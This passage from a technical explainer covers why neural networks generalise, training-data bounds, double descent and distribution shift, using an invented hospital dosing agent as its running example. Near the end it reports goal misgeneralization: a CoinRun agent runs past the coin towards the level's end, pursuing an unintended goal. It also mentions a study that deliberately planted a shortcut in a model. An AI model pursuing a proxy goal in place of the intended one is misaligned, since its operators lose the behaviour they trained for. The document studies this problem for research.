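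The reversed data set makes the classifier look worse than it is, whereas someone deciding whether to trust it worries that it looks better than it is. This difference doesn't defend the standard proofs, because they give the same correction in both directions. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) offers a better defence. It applies the uniform bound to a simpler stand-in for the classifier and separately limits how far the two differ. In the example above, the stand-in could be the classifier without its traces of noise. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of the proof, as long as it isn't applied directly to the trained network. For large networks in ordinary use, the hard part is limiting the difference between the network and its stand-in.

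### Smaller corrections for simpler networks

The correction based on N divides the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among all possible networks, however absurd. But developers can divide it as they like, provided they do so before seeing the training data. They give each possible network h a weight P(h), called the prior, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The correction for h may then fail with probability P(h)·δ. By the Hoeffding bound, a correction of size t fails with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h satisfies

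population error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The total chance of failure is at most the sum of P(h)·δ over all networks h, which is at most δ. "Countable" means the list of networks may be infinite, as long as someone could number its entries. Despite its name, the prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. Wilson stresses that a badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but never invalid.

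A convenient prior comes from file sizes. The developers fix a file format in advance and give a network whose file has C bits a prior of roughly 2^(−C). With a small extra term for stating the length of the file, this gives

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C

The format can take the architecture and the random starting weights as given, so these add nothing to C. There are relatively few short files, so one of them is very unlikely to fit a million cases without capturing a real pattern.

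Suppose the hospital's developers compress their network to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The correction is then √((55,452 + 23 + 3)/2,000,000), or about 17 percentage points. Compressing the weights by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the correction by a factor of only 100.

The held-out cases gave an upper limit of 0.29%. Even if the compressed network made no training errors, the sharper KL formula behind the Hoeffding bound would give a limit of 5.4%. To reach 0.29% with this formula, the network would have to make no training errors and fit in a file of about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte.

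These figures also depend on having a million independent cases, which the hospital doesn't have. If the developers count each 48-hour stay as one case and score it by the share of its hours that the network got wrong, n falls to about 21,000. The correction for the 80,000-bit network then rises to 115 points, and even the sharper formula gives 93%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A file has to specify every weight exactly, although small changes in a trained network's weights often make no difference to its answers. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They replace the single network with a distribution Q over networks, which may depend on the training data. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use to introduce the method, the following holds with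 probability at least 1 − δ:

average population error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values that are equally likely under P, so specifying one of them takes 10 bits. If 256 of the values work equally well and Q is spread evenly over those, the KL term for this weight is ln 4 nats, or 2 bits. Saving 8 bits per weight makes a considerable difference over many thousands of weights.

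If Q puts all its probability on one network, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the same as the countable-hypothesis bound. If Q spreads its probability over several networks, the guarantee covers a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for each answer. It does not directly cover a network deployed with one fixed set of weights.

### Bounds that say something

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017, on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. They started from an ordinary trained network, placed a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, and adjusted that distribution to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. This limited the error rate of the randomised network to 16.1%.

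Zhou and colleagues used compression tools developed to fit networks onto phones. For MNIST with all ten digits, they removed all but 1.5% of a network's 431,000 weights and rounded the rest to a short list of shared values. Adding random noise to the remaining weights let them subtract some bits for precision that the network didn't need. Together, these steps reduced the network's effective size from 168 to 6.2 kilobytes. They also produced the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, using a small network designed for phones. The bound limits the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. The pruned network was wrong on about 40% of the validation images.

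The same paper shows that this kind of bound weakens, as it should, when labels are random. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, then removed more and more weights. All of the networks could lose half their weights with almost no effect on training accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell faster the more random the labels were. The paper also proves that a training method that overfits badly must, on average, produce networks that are hard to compress, because those networks must contain information about which cases they were trained on.

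Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller files by building the compression into training. They fixed a random starting point and random directions for the weights, and trained only the distances to move along those directions. The file only has to contain these distances, which they rounded and encoded efficiently. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%, as it should be.

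Lotfi and colleagues give an upper limit of 58.2% on the error rate for CIFAR-10 when the prior doesn't depend on the training data. The limit falls to 16.6% when the prior is built from part of that data, and Wilson cites this lower figure as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. Lotfi and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into such results. The network learns nearly everything from the first part of the data, and the second part is used for little more than testing the outcome, so the bound is essentially a held-out test.

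Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) had to solve two further problems for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent, so they counted whole documents as cases, much as the hospital could count stays. The Hoeffding bound also requires a loss with an upper limit, which the log loss lacks, so they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing so that no token got a probability near zero.

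They applied this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training a version with 124 million weights in compressed form. The bound on its log loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its measured loss was 10.53, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a measured loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is higher than the loss from random guessing.

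More recent bounds work with individual tokens and allow for the dependence between them. According to Wilson, they cover models with billions of parameters and no longer require training in such a compressed form. In one 2025 bound, the correction for the log loss depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded to a few bits. If developers increase the model and the training text in proportion, the number of parameters per token stays constant and the other two quantities fall, so the correction shrinks as models grow. Rounding the weights still alters the model, but much less than training it in compressed form.

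Than and Phan claim that a guarantee no longer requires altering the network. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and calculate a correction from the counts. They report non-vacuous limits for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks.

This claim has a serious problem, because for a given division into regions, the correction doesn't depend on what the network learned. With the simplest division, it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. If a network had memorised random labels, its training error would be 0 and its certificate would be about 37%, but its population error would be 99.9%. The proof appears to go wrong where it fixes the trained network and then treats the training cases as independent draws, which ignores the dependence the correction is supposed to account for. Unless someone repairs the proof, these figures shouldn't count as guarantees.

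| Source | Task | Network covered | Loss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST, two classes | Randomised, adjusted to suit the bound | Error rate | 16.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST; ImageNet | Pruned and rounded, with random noise | Error rate | 46%; 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST; CIFAR-10; ImageNet | Trained in compressed form | Error rate | 11.6%; 58.2%; 93.5% |
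| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Next token of web text | GPT-2 trained in compressed form | Error rate; log loss with smoothed predictions | 96.4%; 12.12 bits |
| Than and Phan | ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network | The unaltered network | Error rate | 39.6% to 49.8%, proof in doubt |

### What this adds to a held-out test

The training data alone can guarantee very little about the size of the error. A held-out test is the special case in which P(h) = 1, because the developers settled on a single network before looking at the cases. By the Hoeffding bound, 54 held-out cases give a correction of 17 points, the same as a million training cases give for the 80,000-bit network. Anyone who can set aside a few hundred representative cases will learn more from them than from a training-data bound. Such bounds would be most useful where cases are too scarce to hold any back, but a small n makes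 the corrections even larger.

One practical advantage of these guarantees is that they use no test cases, so reuse or leaks can't spoil them. Developers still have to account for every choice they made using the training data. Lotfi and colleagues, for instance, add the bits needed to record such choices to the size of the file.

These bounds are mainly useful for explaining generalisation. Zhou and colleagues describe the purpose of such bounds as providing qualitative evidence that some property of a network matters for generalisation. Here the property is compressibility, and the evidence is fairly good, because the bounds separate networks that learned real patterns from networks that memorised noise. A network that fits its training data and compresses well must have a low population error, but one that compresses poorly may also generalise well. The bounds don't explain why ordinary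 training so often finds compressible networks.

For the dosing agent, a training-data bound would also have the held-out test's main weaknesses, because it assumes i.i.d. cases and limits only the average error.

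## Why trained networks generalise, and what the explanations support

Compression bounds don't explain why ordinary training finds networks that generalise, when many other settings of the weights fit the data equally well. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all 64 training labels, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple, so something other than the fit to the data must favour some functions over others.

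Researchers disagree about whether this inductive bias comes mainly from gradient descent or from the architecture. Linear models are a good place to start because we can work out exactly what training does in them.

### The solution that gradient descent picks

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single case with inputs (2, 1) and label 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit this case exactly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). The gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the input vector, so every training step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). If training starts at (0, 0), the weights stay multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (2, 1).

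This is also the shortest solution. Its squared length is 5, compared with 6.25 and 25 for the other two. Every other solution is (2, 1) plus a vector at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is longer.

The same argument works for n training cases. Put their inputs in the rows of a matrix X and their labels in a vector y. Every gradient is a combination of the rows, so the trained weights have the form w = Xᵀa for some vector a. Fitting the labels requires XXᵀa = y, which gives the minimum-norm solution

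w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

as long as XXᵀ has an inverse. (Wilson prints the more familiar least-squares formula, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but that inverse doesn't exist when there are more weights than cases.) Nothing in the loss rewards short weights. The preference comes from the training method and from starting at zero, and is an example of the implicit bias of gradient descent.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

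Suppose the invented hospital wants to estimate how far a patient's blood pressure is from the average, using cheap sensors. Each sensor reports the true value plus a random error of its own, and the errors vary as much as the true values do. Wilson uses inputs of this kind in a linear model. The developers fit one weight per sensor on 20 patients, and take the minimum-norm solution when many solutions fit. If everything follows a bell curve, and always guessing the average would have a squared error of 1, the expected squared errors on new patients are:

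| Number of sensors | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 1.00 |
| 19 to 21 | No finite average |
| 25 | about 0.23 |
| 100 | about 0.015 |
| 1,000 | about 0.004 |

The error falls, rises and falls again as the number of weights grows, a pattern called double descent. With d sensors, for d up to 18, the error equals 1/(d + 1) × 19/(19 − d). The first factor is the error of the best possible weights, and the second is how much that error is multiplied when the weights are estimated from 20 patients.

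With 20 sensors and 20 patients, exactly one setting of the weights fits every label. That setting usually has large positive and negative weights that cancel out on the training patients but not on new ones. With 1,000 sensors, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest norm spreads its weight almost evenly, so the sensors' errors average out. The extra sensors also add information, which explains part of the improvement. The peak in error, however, comes from the fitting method, since giving each of 18 sensors a weight of 1/19 would produce an error of only 0.05.

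Suppose the 20 training labels contain random errors too, as large as the true values. The model with 1,000 sensors still fits all 20 labels exactly, but its error on new patients, measured against their true pressure, rises only to about 0.07. With 18 sensors, the error rises to 19. Fitting noise with so little effect on new predictions is called benign overfitting. It happens here because a strong pattern runs through all the sensors, while the model fits the label errors using accidental combinations of sensor errors that almost never recur. A developer can't assume that real data meets either condition.

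Double descent also occurs in neural networks. Wilson reproduces it by widening the layers of a standard image network, and traces it back to at least 1989. It is much less clear which solution gradient descent favours in a deep network than in the linear case. One candidate is a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In Johannsen's experiments, small batches gave lower test error than large batches and led to minima that were 11.8 times flatter by one measure. But flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the flatness but not the network's outputs.

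### The neural tangent kernel and feature learning

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but it nearly is for small changes to them. If w₀ is the starting point, then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)·(w − w₀)

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model with these derivatives as its inputs, so the minimum-norm argument applies to it. The neural tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), which measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

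The two-weight network from the worked training step started with weights 0.5 and −1. For positive inputs, the kernel for the number z that enters its sigmoid is 1.25·x·x′. A small training step on the input 2 therefore changes z half as much for the input 1 as for the input 2, and doesn't change it for negative inputs, where the ReLU is off. The first training step moved the weights to 0.354 and −0.927, which lowered the factor 1.25 to 0.98 and so shrank the kernel by about a fifth.

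In an infinitely wide network, each weight hardly has to move, and the kernel stays fixed. Theorists can then prove that training converges and, under further assumptions, that the network generalises. But such a network can't learn new features, which is much of what makes deep networks useful. Wilson gives the example of estimating the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces at the same angle can have very different pixels, and a trained network's inner layers learn to represent them similarly. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how far the kernel moved in one of their own training runs. The change peaked at 4.8 times the size of the original kernel and settled at 2.4 times, so a fixed-kernel theory could not describe that run.

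### A preference built into the architecture

A network can be biased towards simple functions before any training. Mingard and colleagues randomly drew the weights of a network with ten layers of 40 units 100 million times, and recorded which function of seven binary inputs each draw computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how poorly its list of 128 outputs compresses. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost always complex. But the probability that random weights produce a particular function falls roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects nearly cancel, so random weights produce simple functions about as often as complex ones.

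To test whether this preference matters, they weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, which works in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Both versions reached zero training error, but the one with the weaker preference made far more errors on new inputs when the true function was simple. When the true function was very complex, both did badly. This is stronger evidence than earlier studies could offer, because those studies could not change the preference without changing the rest of the network.

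Seven-bit functions are very different from medical records, and the preference for simple functions helps only when the true function is simple in the way the architecture favours. The network with the strong preference most often settled on a function simpler than the true one. The dosing agent could likewise miss an exception for a rare heart condition, because the exception makes the true rule more complex.

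### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson argues that double descent and benign overfitting only look mysterious to people who expect a good model to be a restricted one. A soft inductive bias leaves every function available but favours some over others. His main example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ·wⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty on the weight wⱼ grows with the power j, so the fit uses high powers only where low ones fail. The polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. On three target curves, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, whatever the amount of data. Wilson also reproduces a version of the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method with no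 neural network. The Gaussian process fits every altered label, and its accuracy on new images falls gradually as the share of altered labels rises.

Formally, Wilson relies on countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, where the prior plays the role of the soft bias. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) objects that such bounds can be valid and non-vacuous and still fail to explain why a network generalises. It argues that they depend only on how well networks drawn from the prior already perform. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile such measures are, criticises the compression bounds that Wilson cites. Each bound includes the compressed network's training error, which is often much higher than the original's, so the bound may reflect the compression method more than the network people actually use.

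Wilson makes a good case that these phenomena are not unique to neural networks and don't contradict older theory. His explanation of the preference for simplicity is less complete. He suggests that adding weights enlarges the flat, simple regions faster than the rest, so training is more likely to end up in one, but he calls the reason larger models favour simplicity "a fascinating open question".

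### Is gradient descent needed at all?

If simple solutions make up most of the weight settings that fit the training data, then any method of finding a fit should generalise well. Guess-and-check tests this by redrawing all the weights at random until they fit the training data. The search is not biased towards any of the settings that fit, so if it generalises well, the reason is the architecture and the distribution of the draws.

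Experiments conflict on whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chiang and others found guess-and-check about as good as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that study, and in their own experiments guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

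Alexander and colleagues looked for a setting where they could prove an answer. In their experiments, a model had to recover a 5 × 5 table of numbers from 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table had rank one, meaning all its rows were multiples of a single row. The model was a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them.

Guess-and-check stopped generalising as width increased. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small contributions, so the entries come to resemble independent random numbers. Fifteen measurements then give no information about the ten unmeasured combinations, and a guess that fits the measurements predicts those combinations no better than an unchecked guess. Increasing the depth improved guess-and-check, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. Gradient descent did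 well throughout, though less so with one of the three functions tested.

The width proof covers only activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), which excludes ReLU. The depth proof requires a purely linear model, and the architecture's bias happens to match the ground truth exactly. Still, the width result is, as far as its authors know, the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for generalisation.

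Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result in favour of random draws, this time for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and someone picks weights at random from all those that fit in a larger network of width W and depth D. With high probability, the population error is then at most of the order of

w·d·W·D / n

leaving out logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. The proof counts copies. One can build the small network inside the large one by giving the surplus units such negative biases that they always output zero. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value, so one good small network corresponds to an enormous volume of good large ones. Bad networks that fit all n cases by luck occupy a volume that shrinks exponentially with n.

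With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100, D = 10 and the invented hospital's million cases, the expression comes to 1%, but the omitted factors would make it many times larger. If m labels are wrong, the bound grows by about W·m·d/n, which in this example reaches 100% when 0.5% of the labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang also concede that nobody could train a network this way.

The two theories are compatible. In Alexander and colleagues' setting, the width grows while the number of measurements stays at 15, and Madhow and Wang's bound also becomes vacuous if W grows while n stays fixed. Together they suggest that architecture can account for much of the generalisation when there is plenty of data for the width, and that gradient descent can compensate when there isn't.

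### The signal channel and the reservoir

Litman and Guo follow the kernel as it changes during an actual training run. They treat the errors on all the training cases as one vector. The directions in which training reduced the loss form the "signal channel", and the rest form the "reservoir".

The central result is that error in the reservoir can't affect any prediction on a new case. Gradient descent changes the weights by −Jᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If Jᵀ maps part of g to zero throughout training, that part never changes the weights, so it can't change a prediction. The argument assumes a smooth network, a convex loss and training in continuous small steps, but nothing about where the data come from.

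Litman and Guo explain benign overfitting as label noise trapped in the reservoir. This explanation works for noise that the network hasn't fitted, but less well for a network that fits its wrong labels exactly. Their formula for squared loss puts any error that training has removed in the signal channel, not the reservoir.

A second argument covers noise inside the channel. Real patterns push the weights in the same direction at every step, while the effects of chance features of each batch mostly cancel out. The proof assumes that swapping a couple of training cases would hardly change the relevant gradients, which is doubtful for a network that memorises.

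They report several tests. For squared loss, the theory makes the change in test predictions an exact linear function of the change in training predictions, and the two sides had a correlation of 0.991 in their experiment, with a relative error of 16.5%. They also derived a new training rule, which updates a weight only if

(mean gradient)² > variance of the gradient between cases / (b − 1)

where b is the number of cases in the batch. On a problem in modular arithmetic, where networks typically memorise long before they generalise, the rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out cases after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. When they fine-tuned a small language model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between answers, after reversing 30% of the preferences, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%.

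These results make the rule worth trying, but they are only indirect evidence for the theory behind it, since other theories could also justify ignoring inconsistent gradients. Litman and Guo also present their method as training on population error without validation data. But the derivation covers a single step on a fresh batch, and repeated passes through the same data break its assumptions, so developers would still need to test on held-out data.

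### Measures that try to predict the gap

A correct explanation should give a number that tracks how well different networks generalise, but many proposed measures move in the wrong direction. Wilson, citing Jiang and others (2019), writes that many bounds grow looser as networks gain weights, although larger networks often generalise better.

*Position* tested generalisation measures against learning curves, which show how the error falls as training data are added. One standard PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same curve for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. In the compression bounds, the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. A measure based on marginal likelihood, the probability that weights drawn at random would fit the training data, did better and correctly ranked two-class versions of the three collections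 by difficulty. If this probability is P for m training cases, the error should be at most about ln(1/P)/m. The result fits the view that the architecture's built-in bias matters, at least on these small problems.

No measure of this kind can be accurate in every situation. Suppose a network fits the training labels for 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs. The true function might match the network on all 128 inputs, or only on those 64. The training data and the network are the same in both cases, so any measure calculated from them gives the same number. But the network's error on the other 64 inputs is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, so the number must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar and others (2023) give the general result that no measure can be uniformly tight. Telling the two cases apart requires either an assumption about which functions are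 likely or new labels, which a held-out test provides.

### What this supports for a particular component

For the dosing agent, these explanations make a good held-out result less surprising. Networks of this kind tend to learn simple functions, and a simple function that fits a million varied cases will probably fit most further cases from the same source. That is a reason to expect a low average error, and to check more carefully the groups of patients for whom the simple function may be wrong.

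None of the theories identifies which patients the network will fail on. Madhow and Wang bound a probability over new cases, and Alexander and colleagues average over everything that nobody measured. Litman and Guo can trace how training changed the prediction for a particular patient, but they would need that patient's true outcome to know whether the change made the prediction more accurate.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on the same 64 cases and got many different functions, all with zero training error. Two dosing networks could likewise have the same low held-out error but disagree about an individual patient, which would mean at least one of them is wrong. Agreement would be less conclusive, because networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistake.

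## Checking whether the cases in use resemble the training cases

Two dosing networks that give different outputs for some patients can have the same held-out error on one mix of patients and very different errors on another. The mix can change when the agent moves to another hospital, or over two years at the same one. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the cases in use come from a different distribution than the training cases.

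### Three kinds of shift

The probability of a case with input x and label y is p(x)·p(y given x), the probability of the input times the probability of the label for that input. It also equals p(y)·p(x given y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between training and use.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y given x) stays the same. Suppose the invented hospital's developers trained the network on a general ward, and the agent moves to a ward with much older patients. An 85-year-old with given measurements responds to a dose the same way on either ward, but the agent now encounters many more such patients. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), covariate shift arises naturally when people collect training data for general use or select cases in a biased way.

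In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x given y) stays the same. Suppose an infection that causes falls in blood pressure spreads through the hospital, and the cases with a fall look like earlier ones. If the share of dangerous doses doubles from 10% to 20% and the network still misses 2% of them, its misses rise from 0.2% to 0.4% of all cases. The network's probabilities also become too low. Where it correctly estimated a 10% risk before the infection, it still estimates 10%, but the true risk is now 20%.

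The relation between input and label, p(y given x), can also change. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls this posterior drift. It would happen if the hospital's pharmacy switched to a version of the drug that the body absorbs faster, while the records still showed the same number of milligrams. Some doses that used to be safe would now be dangerous, but the network's inputs would look the same.

### When a small group grows

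Suppose 1% of the hospital's cases come from patients with kidney failure, and the network is wrong about 10% of those but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall error is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

which is what the developers measured. In a kidney hospital, where such patients supply 20% of the cases, the error is

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

The network gives every patient the same answer as before, but its error is ten times as high. The National Academies report that medical imaging systems often have this problem when they move from a university hospital to one that treats, for example, veterans or rural patients.

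The problem was already detectable in the held-out data, where about 10 of the 20 errors would have come from just 100 kidney cases. The exact upper limit on the error rate for those cases would have been about 16%.

### Importance weighting

Developers who know how the mix will change can estimate the new error from the old cases. They multiply the loss on each held-out case by an importance weight,

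w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the input in the training source and q(x) its probability in use. The old source supplies x with probability p(x), and p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), so on average the weighted cases count as often as they would in the new source. For label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y), as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) explains.

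For the kidney hospital, each old kidney case gets a weight of 20 and every other old case a weight of 0.8/0.99 ≈ 0.81. The estimated error is then (10 × 20 + 10 × 0.81)/10,000, or about 2.1%. This estimate is right on average but depends heavily on the 100 kidney cases. Its standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, so the 10,000 old cases give a less precise estimate than 600 labelled cases from the kidney hospital would.

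Developers can also apply the weights to the training loss, but a network that fits every training case almost exactly has a weighted loss near zero whatever the weights are. Weighting may therefore have little effect on what a large network learns.

The developers here knew both shares of kidney patients, but developers usually have to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from data. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either known exactly or never exceeds some limit. The ratio has no limit where there are no training cases. Suppose no doctor ever gave more than 50 milligrams, but 5% of the agent's doses are higher, which can easily happen if the agent searches for good doses itself. No old cases with these higher doses exist to be weighted, so the doses could add anything from 0 to 5 percentage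 points to the deployment error. Importance weighting also fails if the drug has changed, because it assumes that the old labels are still right.

### A bound that allows for all three kinds

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require the relation between input and label to stay the same. For yes-or-no labels and every network h in a class H,

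deployment error of h ≤ population error of h + ½d + λ

Here ½d measures the distance between the training source and the source of cases in use. Two networks in H may disagree at different rates on the two sources, and ½d is the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of networks. λ, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of population error and deployment error that any single network in H achieves.

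The proof uses the network h* that achieves this smallest sum. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most their rate on the training source plus ½d. On the training source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their population errors. The error of h in use is therefore at most its population error plus ½d plus the two errors of h*, which add up to λ.

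A held-out test estimates the population error. Estimating the distance requires inputs from both sources but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction a of the old inputs and a fraction b of the new ones, half the distance is 1 − a − b. In the kidney hospital, the classifier could call every kidney patient "new" and everyone else "old". It would misclassify 1% of the old cases and 80% of the new ones, which gives 1 − 0.01 − 0.80 = 0.19. If two networks in H disagree on exactly the kidney patients, the bound is at least 19.2%, while the real error is 2.1%. The bound is this high because it covers the possibility that the network is wrong about every additional kidney case.

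Large neural networks can fit random labels, so the class of such networks contains two that agree on every old case in the sample and disagree on every new one. The estimate of ½d is then 100 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous.

Nobody can measure λ without labels from deployment, because it includes an error on the deployment source. With the faster-absorbed drug, the inputs are the same as before, so the distance is zero. But if 5% of all cases now have a different label, every network must be wrong about those cases on one source or the other, so λ is at least 5%. Without new labels, the developers would need another reason to believe that λ is small, such as a pharmacist's knowledge that the drug hasn't changed.

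### Shortcuts

The bound treats all networks in a class alike, but some carry over to new sources much better than others. One reason is shortcut features, which predict the label in the training source for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so using it made the network more accurate on the training source, but the ink would be missing wherever the network was used to make that judgement.

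In the invented hospital, nurses might measure blood pressure more often when a patient worries them. The number of measurements would then predict a fall, until the agent moved to a ward where a machine measures everyone every ten minutes. An ordinary held-out test can't detect this, because the shortcut works on the held-out cases too.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Training data often don't determine whether a network uses a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They tested all 50 on ordinary images, artificially damaged images and ObjectNet, a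 collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. The copies' accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damage than on others, and hardly more on ObjectNet than on ordinary images.

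An experiment in the same paper resembles the dosing agent's case. The researchers used the records of 703,782 patients to train 15 networks to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. On the standard test, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure for rare events. The researchers then shifted the recorded times by a fixed amount and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between networks, so the networks had relied on hospital routine to different degrees. When two networks differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times from those that changed in the other.

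An agent trained by reinforcement learning can keep its skills in a new environment but pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

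Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The original agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still influenced it somewhat.

### What newer models show

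These experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, but in 2020 D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a larger image model first trained on 300 million pictures. Copies of the model differed by 0.1 points on ordinary images and by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of language models that differed only in their seed. The larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions remained less consistent across seeds for rare words than for common ones. Larger models may therefore depend less on the seed, but the study didn't test them under distribution shift.

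Models still learn shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) summarises evidence that shortcuts are common across benchmarks, including medical ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected examples for large models that handle both images and text, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find candidates in existing benchmarks. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately produced a shortcut by training a model on 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to treat a mention of ambiance as a sign of a good review. None of these papers repeats the CoinRun test on a frontier model, so they don't show how often such models learn the wrong goal.

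### Does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

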